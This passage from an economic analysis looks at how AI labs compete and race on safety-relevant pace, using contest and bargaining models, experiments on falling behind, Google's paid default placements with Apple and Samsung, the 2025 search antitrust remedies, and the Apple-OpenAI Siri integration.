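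A buyer may also want different things from different suppliers. Protopappas and Rietzke (2025), in *Incentivizing variety in innovation contests with specialized suppliers*, find that a fixed prize can give such a buyer the ideal result if the suppliers have sufficiently different specialities and are otherwise equal. A fixed prize fails if one supplier has an inherent advantage or their specialities are too similar. An auction still works in those cases if the buyer can treat the suppliers differently. A platform that wanted one lab for coding and another for voice would be in a similar position, and the labs would have some reason to specialise instead of all competing for the same overall lead.

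### Powerful buyers and second suppliers

A platform with a billion users can insist on a low price, which might discourage labs from investing. Suppose an improvement costs a lab 3 and is worth 4 to the platform. If the lab has to pay for the training before negotiating, and the platform then keeps half of that value, the lab receives only 2. Foreseeing this, the lab does not make the improvement. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

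But a large buyer can lower a supplier's profit and still give it more reason to invest, as Roman Inderst and Christian Wey found in their 2007 paper *Buyer power and supplier incentives*. The incentive depends on how much of the value of each further improvement the supplier keeps. In the example with models worth 10 and 8, the winner earned little in total but kept the whole value of any improvement.

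A platform's bargaining power may also leave labs' investment in safety unchanged. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes an AI developer that supplies a model to other firms, which build products on it. If those firms gain an alternative, such as another developer or a model that anyone can download, the developer has to lower its fees but invests the same amount in safety. Under the paper's assumptions, a platform that plays labs off against each other takes some of their income without making their models safer or more dangerous.

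A second supplier can help the first make a sale, as Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini showed in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (1988). A buyer that must spend money to adopt a product worries that its only supplier will raise the price later. The supplier can reassure the buyer by inviting a competitor into the market, and may profit from doing so. A platform about to rebuild its assistant around a lab's model has the same worry.

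The first supplier's choices partly determine how easily the platform can switch to another. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a developer that sets a licence fee and decides how open to make its model, knowing that a competitor will arrive later. More openness makes it cheaper for a customer to adapt the model now, but it may also give the customer tools and experience that make switching to the competitor easier. A developer that expects a strong challenger therefore has a reason to be less open, even if that slows adoption.

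How hard the labs race depends heavily on what the second supplier gets. If two labs compete for a licence worth 8 and the better lab gets all of it, each spends 2 on winning it, according to the contest formula. If the better lab gets 6 and the other gets 2, winning is worth only 4 more than losing, and each spends 1. The runner-up's guaranteed share therefore halves spending in this example. It also gives the runner-up money to spend on catching up, which the formula leaves out.

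### Gan's model of labs that share a danger

In these contest models, the only cost of going faster is money. Labs may also care that going faster makes a catastrophe more likely. Gan models that concern for the period between the first AI that can do machine learning engineering by itself and the first AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

In the baseline, three labs compete. A lab that puts more of its computing capacity into capability research reaches the second milestone sooner, which improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. That chance is proportional to e^(−κ*T*), where *T* is the lab's arrival date in months and κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a lab that arrives a year before both rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. The odds would not change if every lab arrived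 a month earlier.

Faster research also leaves less time for safety research. It therefore raises the probability of a catastrophe that would destroy all three labs' profits. Gan works out how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. The measure is the cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk in each month. For the industry as a whole, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, because the only cost is receiving the profits a month later. A lab that chooses its pace alone requires a reduction of

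*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly interest rate of 0.25%, and π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs and a prize share of one half, this comes to 8.3 points, or 33 times the industry's threshold. One reason is that each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The other is that a delay reduces its chance of winning.

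| | Share of computing capacity for capability research | Time between the milestones | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than deriving them from evidence, and chose κ so that racing labs would go at that pace. The model produces the 69-month figure, but that figure depends on those starting numbers and on assumptions about how quickly safety research yields results.

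In the model, making the prize independent of speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first takes full account of the danger it creates, the prize explains only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two estimates is 65%, and it falls to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%. Competition for the prize therefore matters in both cases, but it is the larger cause only when the assumed probability is 75%.

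#### The number of labs

Going from four labs to three lengthens the period between the milestones from 14.6 to 18 months and lowers the risk from 81% to 75%. Each remaining lab slows down when a rival leaves, whereas in the simple contest it spends more.

In both models, an additional rival makes a lab's effort less effective at winning, but the models differ in what a lab stands to lose by going faster. In the simple contest, effort costs the same however many rivals a lab has, so each lab cuts back. In Gan's main version, the expected loss from going faster shrinks as rivals are added. A lab with more rivals expects a smaller part of the prize, so it has less to lose in a catastrophe. Gan also assumes that each lab's research then accounts for a smaller part of the industry's danger. The expected loss falls by more than the benefit of speed does, so the labs speed up.

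If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the others no longer slow down when a fourth leaves the race. In this model, then, whether abstention slows the remaining labs depends on whether each begins to attribute more of the danger to itself.

#### Adding a licence

Gan's labs devote some of their computing capacity to customers but earn nothing from serving them. Gan leaves this revenue out to isolate the incentive to develop faster, so the model does not test the effect of licensing, though its formula allows a rough calculation. In the baseline, the prize is worth three times what each surviving lab has whether or not it wins. If a licence made the prize a third larger, a lab would accept a month's delay only if that reduced the hazard by at least 9.3 points, up from 8.3, and the labs would go faster.

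If the platform instead divided the same money equally among the labs, the figure would fall to 7.2 points. The labs would slow down because each would have more to lose in a catastrophe and nothing more to gain from winning. The simple contest leaves out this potential loss, so an equal split had no effect there. A platform that wanted to slow the race would slow it more by spreading its business across labs, regardless of small differences in quality, than by withholding it, provided the labs take the danger seriously.

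#### Openness and one lab's restraint

Gan finds that if all labs published their capability findings at once, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full consequences of its research through the shared frontier. In reality, labs publish late and keep some findings private, which gives them a reason to race again. Licensing is much less open than this, because the other labs don't get access to the winner's methods.

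One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk far less than a common rule would. When one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow so little that, by Gan's formula, they arrive only about two months later. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring.

If one lab restrains itself slightly, its rivals can speed up. They slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab has without it, where *N* is the number of labs. That threshold is three times for three labs and eight times for four. A platform that stops its own research resembles a lab that restrains itself, except that it may also offer its former rivals something new to compete for.

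### Other models of the race

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is more favourable to restraint by one firm. They told UChicago Harris (2026) that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. A platform's announcement that it will license could be such a commitment, but only if the platform would find it hard to resume research. If the platform rents its unused chips to the remaining labs, its withdrawal reduces the number of racers without reducing the industry's resources.

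*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low compared with the profits, both firms race at full speed. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A licence that went to the best model would probably favour racing, because it would make being ahead more profitable.

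In this model, a firm that has fallen behind always races to catch up, even when the leader holds back. Secrecy also makes restraint harder to maintain, because a firm that can develop an AI model internally for months can build a large lead before its rival reacts.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, reaches a related conclusion about firms that cannot start again once they stop. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop eventually, as long as the danger becomes large enough. If they find out too slowly, neither may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. A firm also has little reason to stop first if it believes its rival will continue regardless. A platform's withdrawal is public, but the remaining labs learn nothing from it about each other's plans. They would still need some way to check whether their closest competitors were slowing down.

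None of these models includes a large buyer. They help explain how labs might respond to having one fewer competitor, but not how they would respond to a new contract at the same time.

### What happens to a lab that falls behind

A platform's contract may go to only one lab, and the others might respond by taking more risks. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a simpler version of this idea in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them to play rival technology companies.

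In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development for their companies. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned more in that round. Every game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company that was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, far more than it could usually earn from the rounds. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

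Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People often made unsafe choices in every group, and about equally often in the 60% and 90% groups.

The result about falling behind is weak and comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just chosen safe development, each additional step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05). In a version that did not account for a player's first choice, the effect was smaller (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the effect disappeared. In a single estimate covering all situations, players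 who were ahead chose unsafe development slightly more often, although this could have been chance.

The rival's behaviour predicted a player's choices much better. After a rival made an unsafe choice, the odds that the player would do the same roughly doubled, and this held in every version of the main analysis. These figures do not show that one choice caused the next, because earlier choices by both players shape each new one.

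The game also had only two players, whereas a lab that loses a contract usually has several rivals. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more companies but has AI models play it. The models' strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's, which makes them a poor guide to how lab managers would behave.

Losing a contract is also different from being a step behind in the game. The losing lab loses revenue and users, but its model may be nearly as good as the winner's. The experiment gives only slight reason to expect the lab to cut corners because of that loss. It gives more reason to expect a reaction if the winner visibly shortens its safety testing, and labs that never bid for the contract might react the same way.

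Contest theory suggests that a losing lab may give up. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) analyses contests made up of a series of battles. In a tug-of-war, where a contestant wins by getting a set number of battles ahead, the long struggle back discourages whoever is behind. Total effort then stays well below the value of the prize, however large the required lead. In a contest that requires many wins in a row, a single loss wipes out the leader's progress, and total effort can come close to the value of the prize. Frontier AI seems closer to the second kind, because a new model can end a rival's lead within months.

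In the four-firm example, a long contract with one lab would cut the prize for the next model from 48 back to 40, and each lab's spending from 10.7 to 8.9. If the platform will choose again in a year, the losing labs can still compete for that 8 and will know which model they must beat.

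## Google's payments for default placement on Apple and Samsung devices

Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, the browser on every iPhone. This is the best-documented case of a platform giant earning money by leaving a technology to another firm, because a government lawsuit made many of the terms public. The same bargaining logic explains both Google's payments to Apple and a platform's payments to an AI lab for a licence.

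### Who pays whom

Let *a* be what a lab gains from a deal compared with its outside option, and *b* what the platform gains compared with its own. If the lab pays the platform an amount *t*, the lab keeps *a* − *t* and the platform ends up with *b* + *t*. Two parties with equal bargaining power split the total gain evenly, so *a* − *t* = *b* + *t*, which gives

*t* = (*a* − *b*)/2

Whichever side gains more pays the other, and a negative figure means that the platform pays. If *a* + *b* is below zero, there is no deal. The formula works equally well for a search company. Three invented cases, in billions of dollars a year, show the range:

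| | Lab's gain *a* | Platform's gain *b* | Payment | Each side's final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement that brings the lab a lot of advertising | 30 | 2 | Lab pays 14 | 16 |
| Equal gains | 5 | 5 | None | 5 |
| Model that runs under the platform's brand | −0.5 | 2.5 | Platform pays 1.5 | 1 |

When both sides gain equally, no money changes hands. In the last case, the lab spends 0.5 on serving the platform's users and gains no users of its own, so the platform has to cover that cost and share some of its gain. Apple's 2026 licence of Gemini for Siri resembles this case, while the search deal resembles the first.

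A strong rival search engine increases the payment Apple can get from Google, even if Apple never uses the rival. Suppose the rival offers Apple a deal worth 10. Choosing Google is worth 2 to Apple before any payment, so *b* falls from 2 to −8. Google then has to pay 19 instead of 14, and its own gain drops from 16 to 11.

Google's outside option also affects the payment. If Google lost the placement, a rival might grow strong enough to take another 6 of its business elsewhere. That would raise *a* to 36 and the payment, with no rival offer, to 17. The extra 6 is part of the preemption incentive in Katz and Shapiro's model because it comes from comparing a win by Google with a win by a rival.

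### The search deal on the iPhone

Google became Safari's default search engine in 2002, and in 2005 its co-founder Sergey Brin proposed sharing revenue with Apple, according to the TBPN Digest (2025). The Digest reports that Google most recently paid Apple $20 billion a year, and that Apple's share was 36% of Google's revenue from Safari searches, a figure that emerged in testimony in 2023. At that rate, Safari searches would have brought Google about $56 billion a year, leaving it about $36 billion before its own costs.

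With equal bargaining power, a payment of $20 billion means that Google's gain before the payment exceeded Apple's by $40 billion. If Apple's own gain was close to zero, Google must have expected to lose about 70% of its Safari revenue without the deal. The court's August 2024 ruling cites a similar internal projection, that Google would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple's mobile devices if Apple replaced it as the default. If the true loss was smaller, Apple either had attractive alternatives or bargained from a stronger position than the formula assumes.

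Google's contract with Apple was exclusive in that Google was the default search engine from the moment a buyer switched on an iPhone, though users could choose another in the settings. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through such agreements with browser developers, device makers and mobile carriers. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies, he wrote that Google had paid billions to lock up the most efficient channels for distributing a search engine.

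In August 2024 Apple and Google agreed to extend the arrangement to visual search by bringing Google Lens, which searches from a picture instead of typed words, to Apple's devices. Google again pays Apple a share of the advertising revenue.

### Whether the payments kept Apple out of search

Apple had the money and some of the technology to build a search engine, but Mehta found in the 2024 ruling that the revenue share gave it a strong reason not to. He cited a 2018 Apple analysis estimating that Apple would lose more than $12 billion in revenue over the first five years after a split from Google, even if it kept 80% of the searches.

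Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, gave a different explanation in a December 2024 court declaration. He said a search engine would cost billions of dollars and take many years to build, that AI was making the investment riskier, and that Apple did not want to build the targeted advertising business needed to fund it. By his account, Apple would have stayed out of search even without Google's payments.

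Google's payments kept Apple from building a search engine only if that engine would have made a profit, but less than Google paid. Suppose, using invented figures, that the engine would earn 15 a year and cost 6, for a profit of 9. Apple would not build it while Google was paying 20, but would if the payments stopped and nobody replaced them. If the engine would earn only 5, Apple would not build it in either case.

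No one outside Apple can check this directly. Cue had an interest in saying that a ban on payments would not create a new competitor, since Apple stood to lose its income from them. But the 2018 analysis, which measured what Apple would lose by leaving Google, does not show that Apple would have built a search engine if Google had paid nothing. The safest conclusion is that the payments made entry much less attractive, somewhat as the licence does in Gallini's model.

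### What happened to rivals' incentive to invest

According to the District Court, the agreements also kept rivals from collecting the searches and user data they needed to improve, and discouraged investment and market entry. A search engine with few users has less data to improve its results and earns less from advertisers, so it has less to offer a phone maker for the next default placement.

Under the bargaining formula, a better product can still lose, because a platform and a supplier have the most to share when *a* + *b* is largest. In the earlier example, a deal between Apple and Google is worth 32 in total. A rival's better search engine might be worth 5 to Apple instead of 2, but the rival might gain only 10 from the placement because it earns less from each search. That deal would be worth 15. The rival would have to create another 17 of value before it could outbid Google, so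 a modest improvement would not be enough.

This differs from the contest between nearly equal labs, where a small improvement can decide who wins. A large prize encourages effort only from firms with a realistic chance of winning it. In search, one firm was far ahead in earnings, and Mehta described the market as frozen. Microsoft believed that adding AI to its search products had closed the quality gap with Google, at least on desktop computers, but no new distributor made Bing its default, according to Tech Policy Press's account of the remedies decision.

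A paid default therefore rewards companies for making money from users as well as for building a good product. If such deals became standard for AI assistants, a lab with a large advertising business could outbid a lab with a slightly better model. Labs might then put more effort into advertising and subscriptions, and the placement would add less to the race for capability than a licence awarded to the best model.

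### How strongly defaults hold users

A default is worth paying for only if users would choose differently, or not choose at all, without it. The best evidence on this comes from *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 2,354 US desktop users from an online survey panel and used a browser extension to record their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. At the start, 96% did most of their searching on Google.

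The researchers assigned people at random to a control group, in which market shares did not change, or to one of three other groups. For people who began as Google users, the results were:

| Group | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people to choose a default search engine and helped them set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Switch bonus | Offered most people $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose again without payment | 58% of those offered $10 switched, and 33% of these kept Bing |
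| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among them was 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months |

Asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference, so the effort of changing a setting did not explain why they stayed with Google. Many changed their minds after using Bing, and 66% of those who chose to keep it said it was better than they had expected. Bing users who tried Google, by contrast, learned little. Default placement protects Google partly by keeping people from finding out that they might be content with another search engine.

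Inattention also matters. In the default change group, 38% of the people who kept using Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users give no lasting attention to which search engine they have. Many others care only a little. An offer of $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31% among the Google users who received it, although a quarter of searches still went to Google when the offer was $25.

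For some participants, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary search results. They noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could have been chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. If users respond this weakly to quality, the default supplier loses few users by neglecting its product, and a rival gains few by improving. Pressure to improve would then have to come mostly from the platform when it chooses a supplier.

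The researchers also used their results to simulate changes to the whole American desktop market. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 points, from 11% to 50%. Google would lose about 44% of its searches, a smaller share than it projected losing on Apple's mobile devices. The difference is not surprising, because the experiment covered only desktop browsers and a default may be harder to change on a phone. The simulated change would also leave consumers worse off by $73 each per year, since many strongly prefer Google.

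These results may not apply fully to AI assistants. The participants were better educated and had higher incomes than American adults overall, and people who take surveys for money may respond more readily to a $10 offer. More importantly, Google and Bing do much the same thing. ChatGPT won tens of millions of users who had to seek it out, so people will leave a default when they see a clear benefit in doing so. Defaults will probably matter more for AI if the leading assistants come to seem interchangeable. An assistant that remembers years of a user's conversations may also be harder to leave than a search engine.

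### Gemini on Samsung phones

Google now pays for the placement of its AI assistant too. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google executive, described the contract with Samsung at the remedies hearings in spring 2025. The agreement took effect on January 1, 2025, covers Samsung's Android phones and tablets worldwide, and runs to the end of 2027, with an automatic renewal for 2028. Either company can end it once a year.

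Samsung receives a fixed monthly payment that depends on how much people use Gemini, a bounty for each device activated, and a share of Gemini's advertising and subscription revenue on qualifying devices. The District Court redacted the amounts in its public opinion. Samsung receives the fixed payments and bounties before Gemini has much advertising revenue to share, so Google carries more of the risk than it would under a simple revenue share.

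In return, Samsung must install the Gemini app on new phones and make Gemini the assistant that answers by default when the user holds the side button or says the wake phrase. If the phone is powerful enough, Samsung must also install Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the device. The monthly payment gives Samsung a reason to encourage people to use Gemini after they buy the phone.

The contract is not exclusive, so Samsung may install other companies' assistants, give them their own wake phrases, and put them on the home screen. But a long press of the side button can open only one assistant by default, and Google has paid for that position. A rival assistant on the same phone may therefore reach far fewer people.

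Fitzgerald testified that Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity had also pitched their assistants to Samsung. Such offers give Samsung better alternatives, which raises the amount Google must pay. Samsung has since used its freedom to work with others, announcing in February 2026 that its Galaxy S26 phones would offer Perplexity's assistant alongside Gemini. This is a form of multi-sourcing, although the assistants still compete for the most convenient position.

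In April 2025, days before the hearings began, Google and Samsung signed a separate search contract for the United States that lasted only until the end of September. Samsung could decide device by device, and for each place where a user can start a search, whether to use Google and collect the payment. Earlier contracts had tied more of these placements together. Mehta took the looser terms as a sign that his 2024 ruling was already changing how Google dealt with its partners.

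Google's contracts with Motorola were at first more restrictive toward rivals. Under a marketing agreement for the second half of 2024, Motorola could not use Google's money to promote other companies' AI assistants. Motorola was also unsure whether offering another assistant would violate its revenue-sharing agreement. Google clarified this in a letter on April 17, 2025, just before the hearings. A platform that fears losing its payments may avoid other labs even when its contract does not clearly forbid working with them.

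### The 2025 remedies

In September 2025, Mehta rejected the most drastic proposed remedies. Google kept Chrome and Android, and did not have to show users a screen for choosing a search engine. It could also continue to pay for default placement, because Mehta concluded that a ban on payments would hurt phone makers, browser developers and other partners, in some cases severely. He wrote that he was "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if competition did not recover, according to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*.

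Under the judgment, which lasts six years, Google may no longer demand exclusivity for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It cannot require partners to place any of these products in order to get access to the Play Store, Android's main source of apps, or pay for placement of one on condition that the partner also takes another. Partners must be free to offer rival search engines, browsers and AI products.

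Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors. Mehta expected that OpenAI could qualify, so a lab may get data that helps its assistant find information on the web. The benefit may be modest. In a more speculative part of their study, Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's search and click data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click on from 23.5% to 24.8%.

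#### Why the judgment covers generative AI

The case was about search, and no witness at the first trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By 2025, chatbots had become central to the case. Mehta wanted to prevent Google from using its power in search to dominate AI assistants too, even though nobody had shown that it had a monopoly in that market.

The two sides then disagreed about which AI products the judgment should cover. The government proposed covering any product that used generative AI. Mehta thought this far too broad, since it would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos that have nothing to do with search. In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, issued that December, he limited the definition to products with a principal function of answering questions on a wide range of topics using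 public information, a definition that clearly covers Gemini.

Google also wanted looser rules for Gemini than for Search. Its proposal would have let it license Google Maps only to phone makers that also distributed Gemini. Google argued that it had no market power in AI and that competitors were free to make similar deals. Mehta refused and applied parallel rules to Gemini and Search. He also barred Google from imposing such conditions informally, for example by declining to license an app to a phone maker that would not distribute Gemini.

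The rule matters to other labs because a phone maker can hardly do without Maps and YouTube. A lab with nothing comparable could not match a bundle that included them, however good its model was. Google must now win the placement with Gemini itself and with money.

#### One-year contracts

Google was willing to let partners leave a longer contract once a year without a penalty. The government wanted every contract to end after a year because it feared that Google would otherwise discourage partners from leaving, for example by raising the payments each year they stayed. In his December opinion, Mehta sided with the government, partly because evidence from the first trial showed no meaningful competitive rebidding for the search agreements.

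A contract that a platform can leave after 12 months can have different effects from one that expires after 12 months. If the platform only has a right to leave, the existing supplier stays unless someone at the platform makes a case for changing. If the contract expires, the platform has to negotiate again, and rivals know when to make an offer. Samsung's Gemini agreement runs for three years with an annual exit. Google proposed that structure and Mehta rejected it, so under the judgment Google could not sign a new contract on those terms.

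### Where the appeals stand

Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the federal appeals court in Washington to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that joined the case also want a ban on payments for default status. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, they argue that Google could otherwise use the profits of its past conduct to buy future defaults.

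Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding. It mainly argues that it won the contracts because it had the better product, and that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so the appeals were still open at the start of December 2026. In the trial court, the parties are still arguing about how to carry out the remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google accuses the government of asking for more than Mehta ordered.

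In the example where *a* is 30 and *b* is 2, Apple prefers Google by 2 even without payment. If a ban stopped Google from paying and no rival made an offer, Apple would keep Google as the default without being paid. Google's gain would rise from 16 to 30, and Apple's would fall from 16 to 2. But if rivals could still pay, one of them could win the placement by offering Apple slightly more than 2. A ban that covered AI assistants would therefore make placement on phones much cheaper for Google's rivals and reduce what the platforms earn from it. It would also give the platforms more reason to build their own products.

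### How short, non-exclusive contracts change the prize

Annual renegotiation gives rivals, particularly those in generative AI, a regular chance to compete for important placements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025). More frequent chances do not necessarily increase total effort. Suppose a placement is worth 8 a year, after payments to the platform, to whichever of three equal labs wins it. By the simple contest formula, the labs together spend 26.7 to win a five-year exclusive contract worth 40. If there are instead five one-year contracts worth 8 each, they spend 5.3 on each, or 26.7 in all.

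Contract length changes only the timing of the spending. A five-year contract concentrates it before a single signing, while annual contracts spread it out. With annual contracts, a lab would need a competitive new model at each renewal, which could tempt it to shorten safety testing when a release is running late. A five-year contract would create that temptation only once.

A non-exclusive contract eases the competition if the runners-up are sure of a share of the money. But if a platform merely allows several assistants on its phones and users rarely open any except the default, the prize remains close to 8. For Samsung's phones, the effect depends on how many people use an assistant other than the one behind the side button, which cannot be determined from the contract's terms alone.

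Short contracts may also discourage work that is useful on only one platform. Suppose adapting an assistant to a phone costs $10 million and brings in $3 million a year. A lab would recover that cost under a five-year contract but not under a one-year contract. With only a year, it would rather spend the money on a better general model, which it can sell to everyone. Labs would then compete less on integration and more on capability.

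A year as the default is probably worth most to a lab that people have not tried. In the search experiment, Google users learned something about Bing by using it, while Bing users already knew what Google was like. A little-known lab could keep some of its new users after losing the contract, so it has a reason to bid more than the year's revenue. Google would mainly be paying to keep people from finding out what a rival is like.

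Some observers doubt that annual contracts will change much. According to Tech Policy Press, no other company can outbid Google for search placement, however short the contract. Quartz sees Apple as the main beneficiary, because its deal with Google now comes up for renewal every year. Both views seem right for search, where Google earns far more from each user than anyone else does. In AI assistants, several labs have comparable models and a lot of capital, and OpenAI has hoped for a deal with Apple like Google's in search. These labs could bid seriously against Google, but whether they can pay as much depends on how much they can make from the users they win.

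## Apple and OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: distribution instead of payment

On June 10, 2024, Apple and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, would work inside Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Reportedly, neither company paid the other any money. Google, by contrast, pays Apple billions of dollars a year for a much more prominent place on the iPhone. OpenAI expected to benefit by gaining new users and subscribers, but it gained far fewer than it had hoped. By the end of 2026, Apple and OpenAI were suing each other over AI devices.

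### What the companies agreed

ChatGPT reached the iPhone in December 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI features in its operating systems. Siri still answered many requests itself. When it couldn't, users could turn to ChatGPT, but they had to go through several steps to activate the feature and agree to send the request to another company, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of court papers.

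Those papers come from a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, against Apple and OpenAI. OpenAI told the court that the feature worked only on the latest iPhones, and that the company could train its models on a user's requests only if the user had linked a ChatGPT account, according to Belanger's *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* (2025). Apple's lawyers called the agreement "expressly not exclusive", quoted in The Star's *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk's suit over competition claims* (2025). OpenAI had asked for two years of exclusivity, but Apple refused.

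The financial terms come from press reports. Bloomberg reported in June 2024 that Apple would not pay OpenAI and considered the exposure OpenAI would get worth at least as much as money. People could buy a ChatGPT subscription in the iPhone's settings, and Apple kept a share of the price. OpenAI's executives expected "billions of dollars per year" from these subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Threatens Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Failed' Siri Integration*, which summarises a later press report. At $20 a month, the standard price when the companies made the deal, OpenAI would need more than 8 million extra subscribers to bring in $2 billion a year, before Apple's share.

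OpenAI did not get the advantage of being the default in Siri, although Apple reportedly described the agreement as comparable to its search deal with Google. Google answers searches in Safari unless the user changes a setting, whereas Siri remained the iPhone's assistant and ChatGPT was an optional second step. In the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues, asking people to choose a search engine barely changed which one they used, but people who were paid to change their default for two days often kept the new one.

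In the bargaining formula used for the search deal, no money changes hands when both sides expect to gain equally. The formula treats those gains as fixed, but Apple could change OpenAI's gain after signing by deciding how prominently to show ChatGPT, a risk that a lab paid in cash would not face. Apple's share of subscription revenue gave it some reason to show ChatGPT prominently. Suppose good placement would bring in subscriptions worth 100, of which Apple keeps 20. If Apple expects to lose 30 because its users grow attached to another company's assistant, it will not give ChatGPT that placement, and OpenAI will miss out on the other 80. Raising Apple's share to 40 would make the placement worthwhile for Apple and still leave OpenAI with 60.

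### How it turned out

In a filing that became public on September 23, 2026, OpenAI said it was disappointed with the integration, which it had hoped would improve its standing and bring in subscribers through the association with Apple. A month after the launch, OpenAI judged the start slow and lowered its forecast of weekly users, according to 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's report on the filing. OpenAI also said in the filing that by the time xAI sued in August 2025, it was clear that the integration was "dramatically underperforming", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’*. News accounts of the filing don't give the forecast or the number of people who used the feature.

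The two main reasons given in the filing are that few people used Apple Intelligence and that the consent steps put off some of those who did. In May 2026, people close to OpenAI had given the press a longer list of complaints. Users had to say or type "ChatGPT" to get its answers, and the answers in Siri contained less than those in ChatGPT's own app, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* (2026). OpenAI had also expected a prime position in Siri and a place in more of Apple's apps. When Apple added ChatGPT to Image Playground, its app for making pictures, it mentioned the name only in footnotes, as iDrop News notes in *The Honeymoon is Over*.

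The complaint that users have to name ChatGPT may be overstated. Nusca's *OpenAI may take legal action against Apple over Siri’s ChatGPT integration* (2026) describes a journalist asking Siri that month whether OpenAI had ever sued Apple. Siri treated the question as complex and passed it to ChatGPT.

OpenAI has an interest in this account. xAI accuses it of using the deal to shut out rivals, and that accusation is weaker if few people used the integration. OpenAI had also been considering a breach-of-contract claim against Apple, which would be stronger if Apple was at fault for the failure. However, OpenAI lowered its forecast in January 2025, seven months before xAI sued, so it is unlikely to have done so to influence that case. There is therefore good reason to believe that the results were poor, but OpenAI's explanation for them deserves more doubt.

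Another likely cause is that ChatGPT was already famous. Anyone who wanted it on an iPhone could install the app, which gave fuller answers, so the integration could add subscribers only from people who had not installed it. A little-known lab might have gained more from the same place in Siri.

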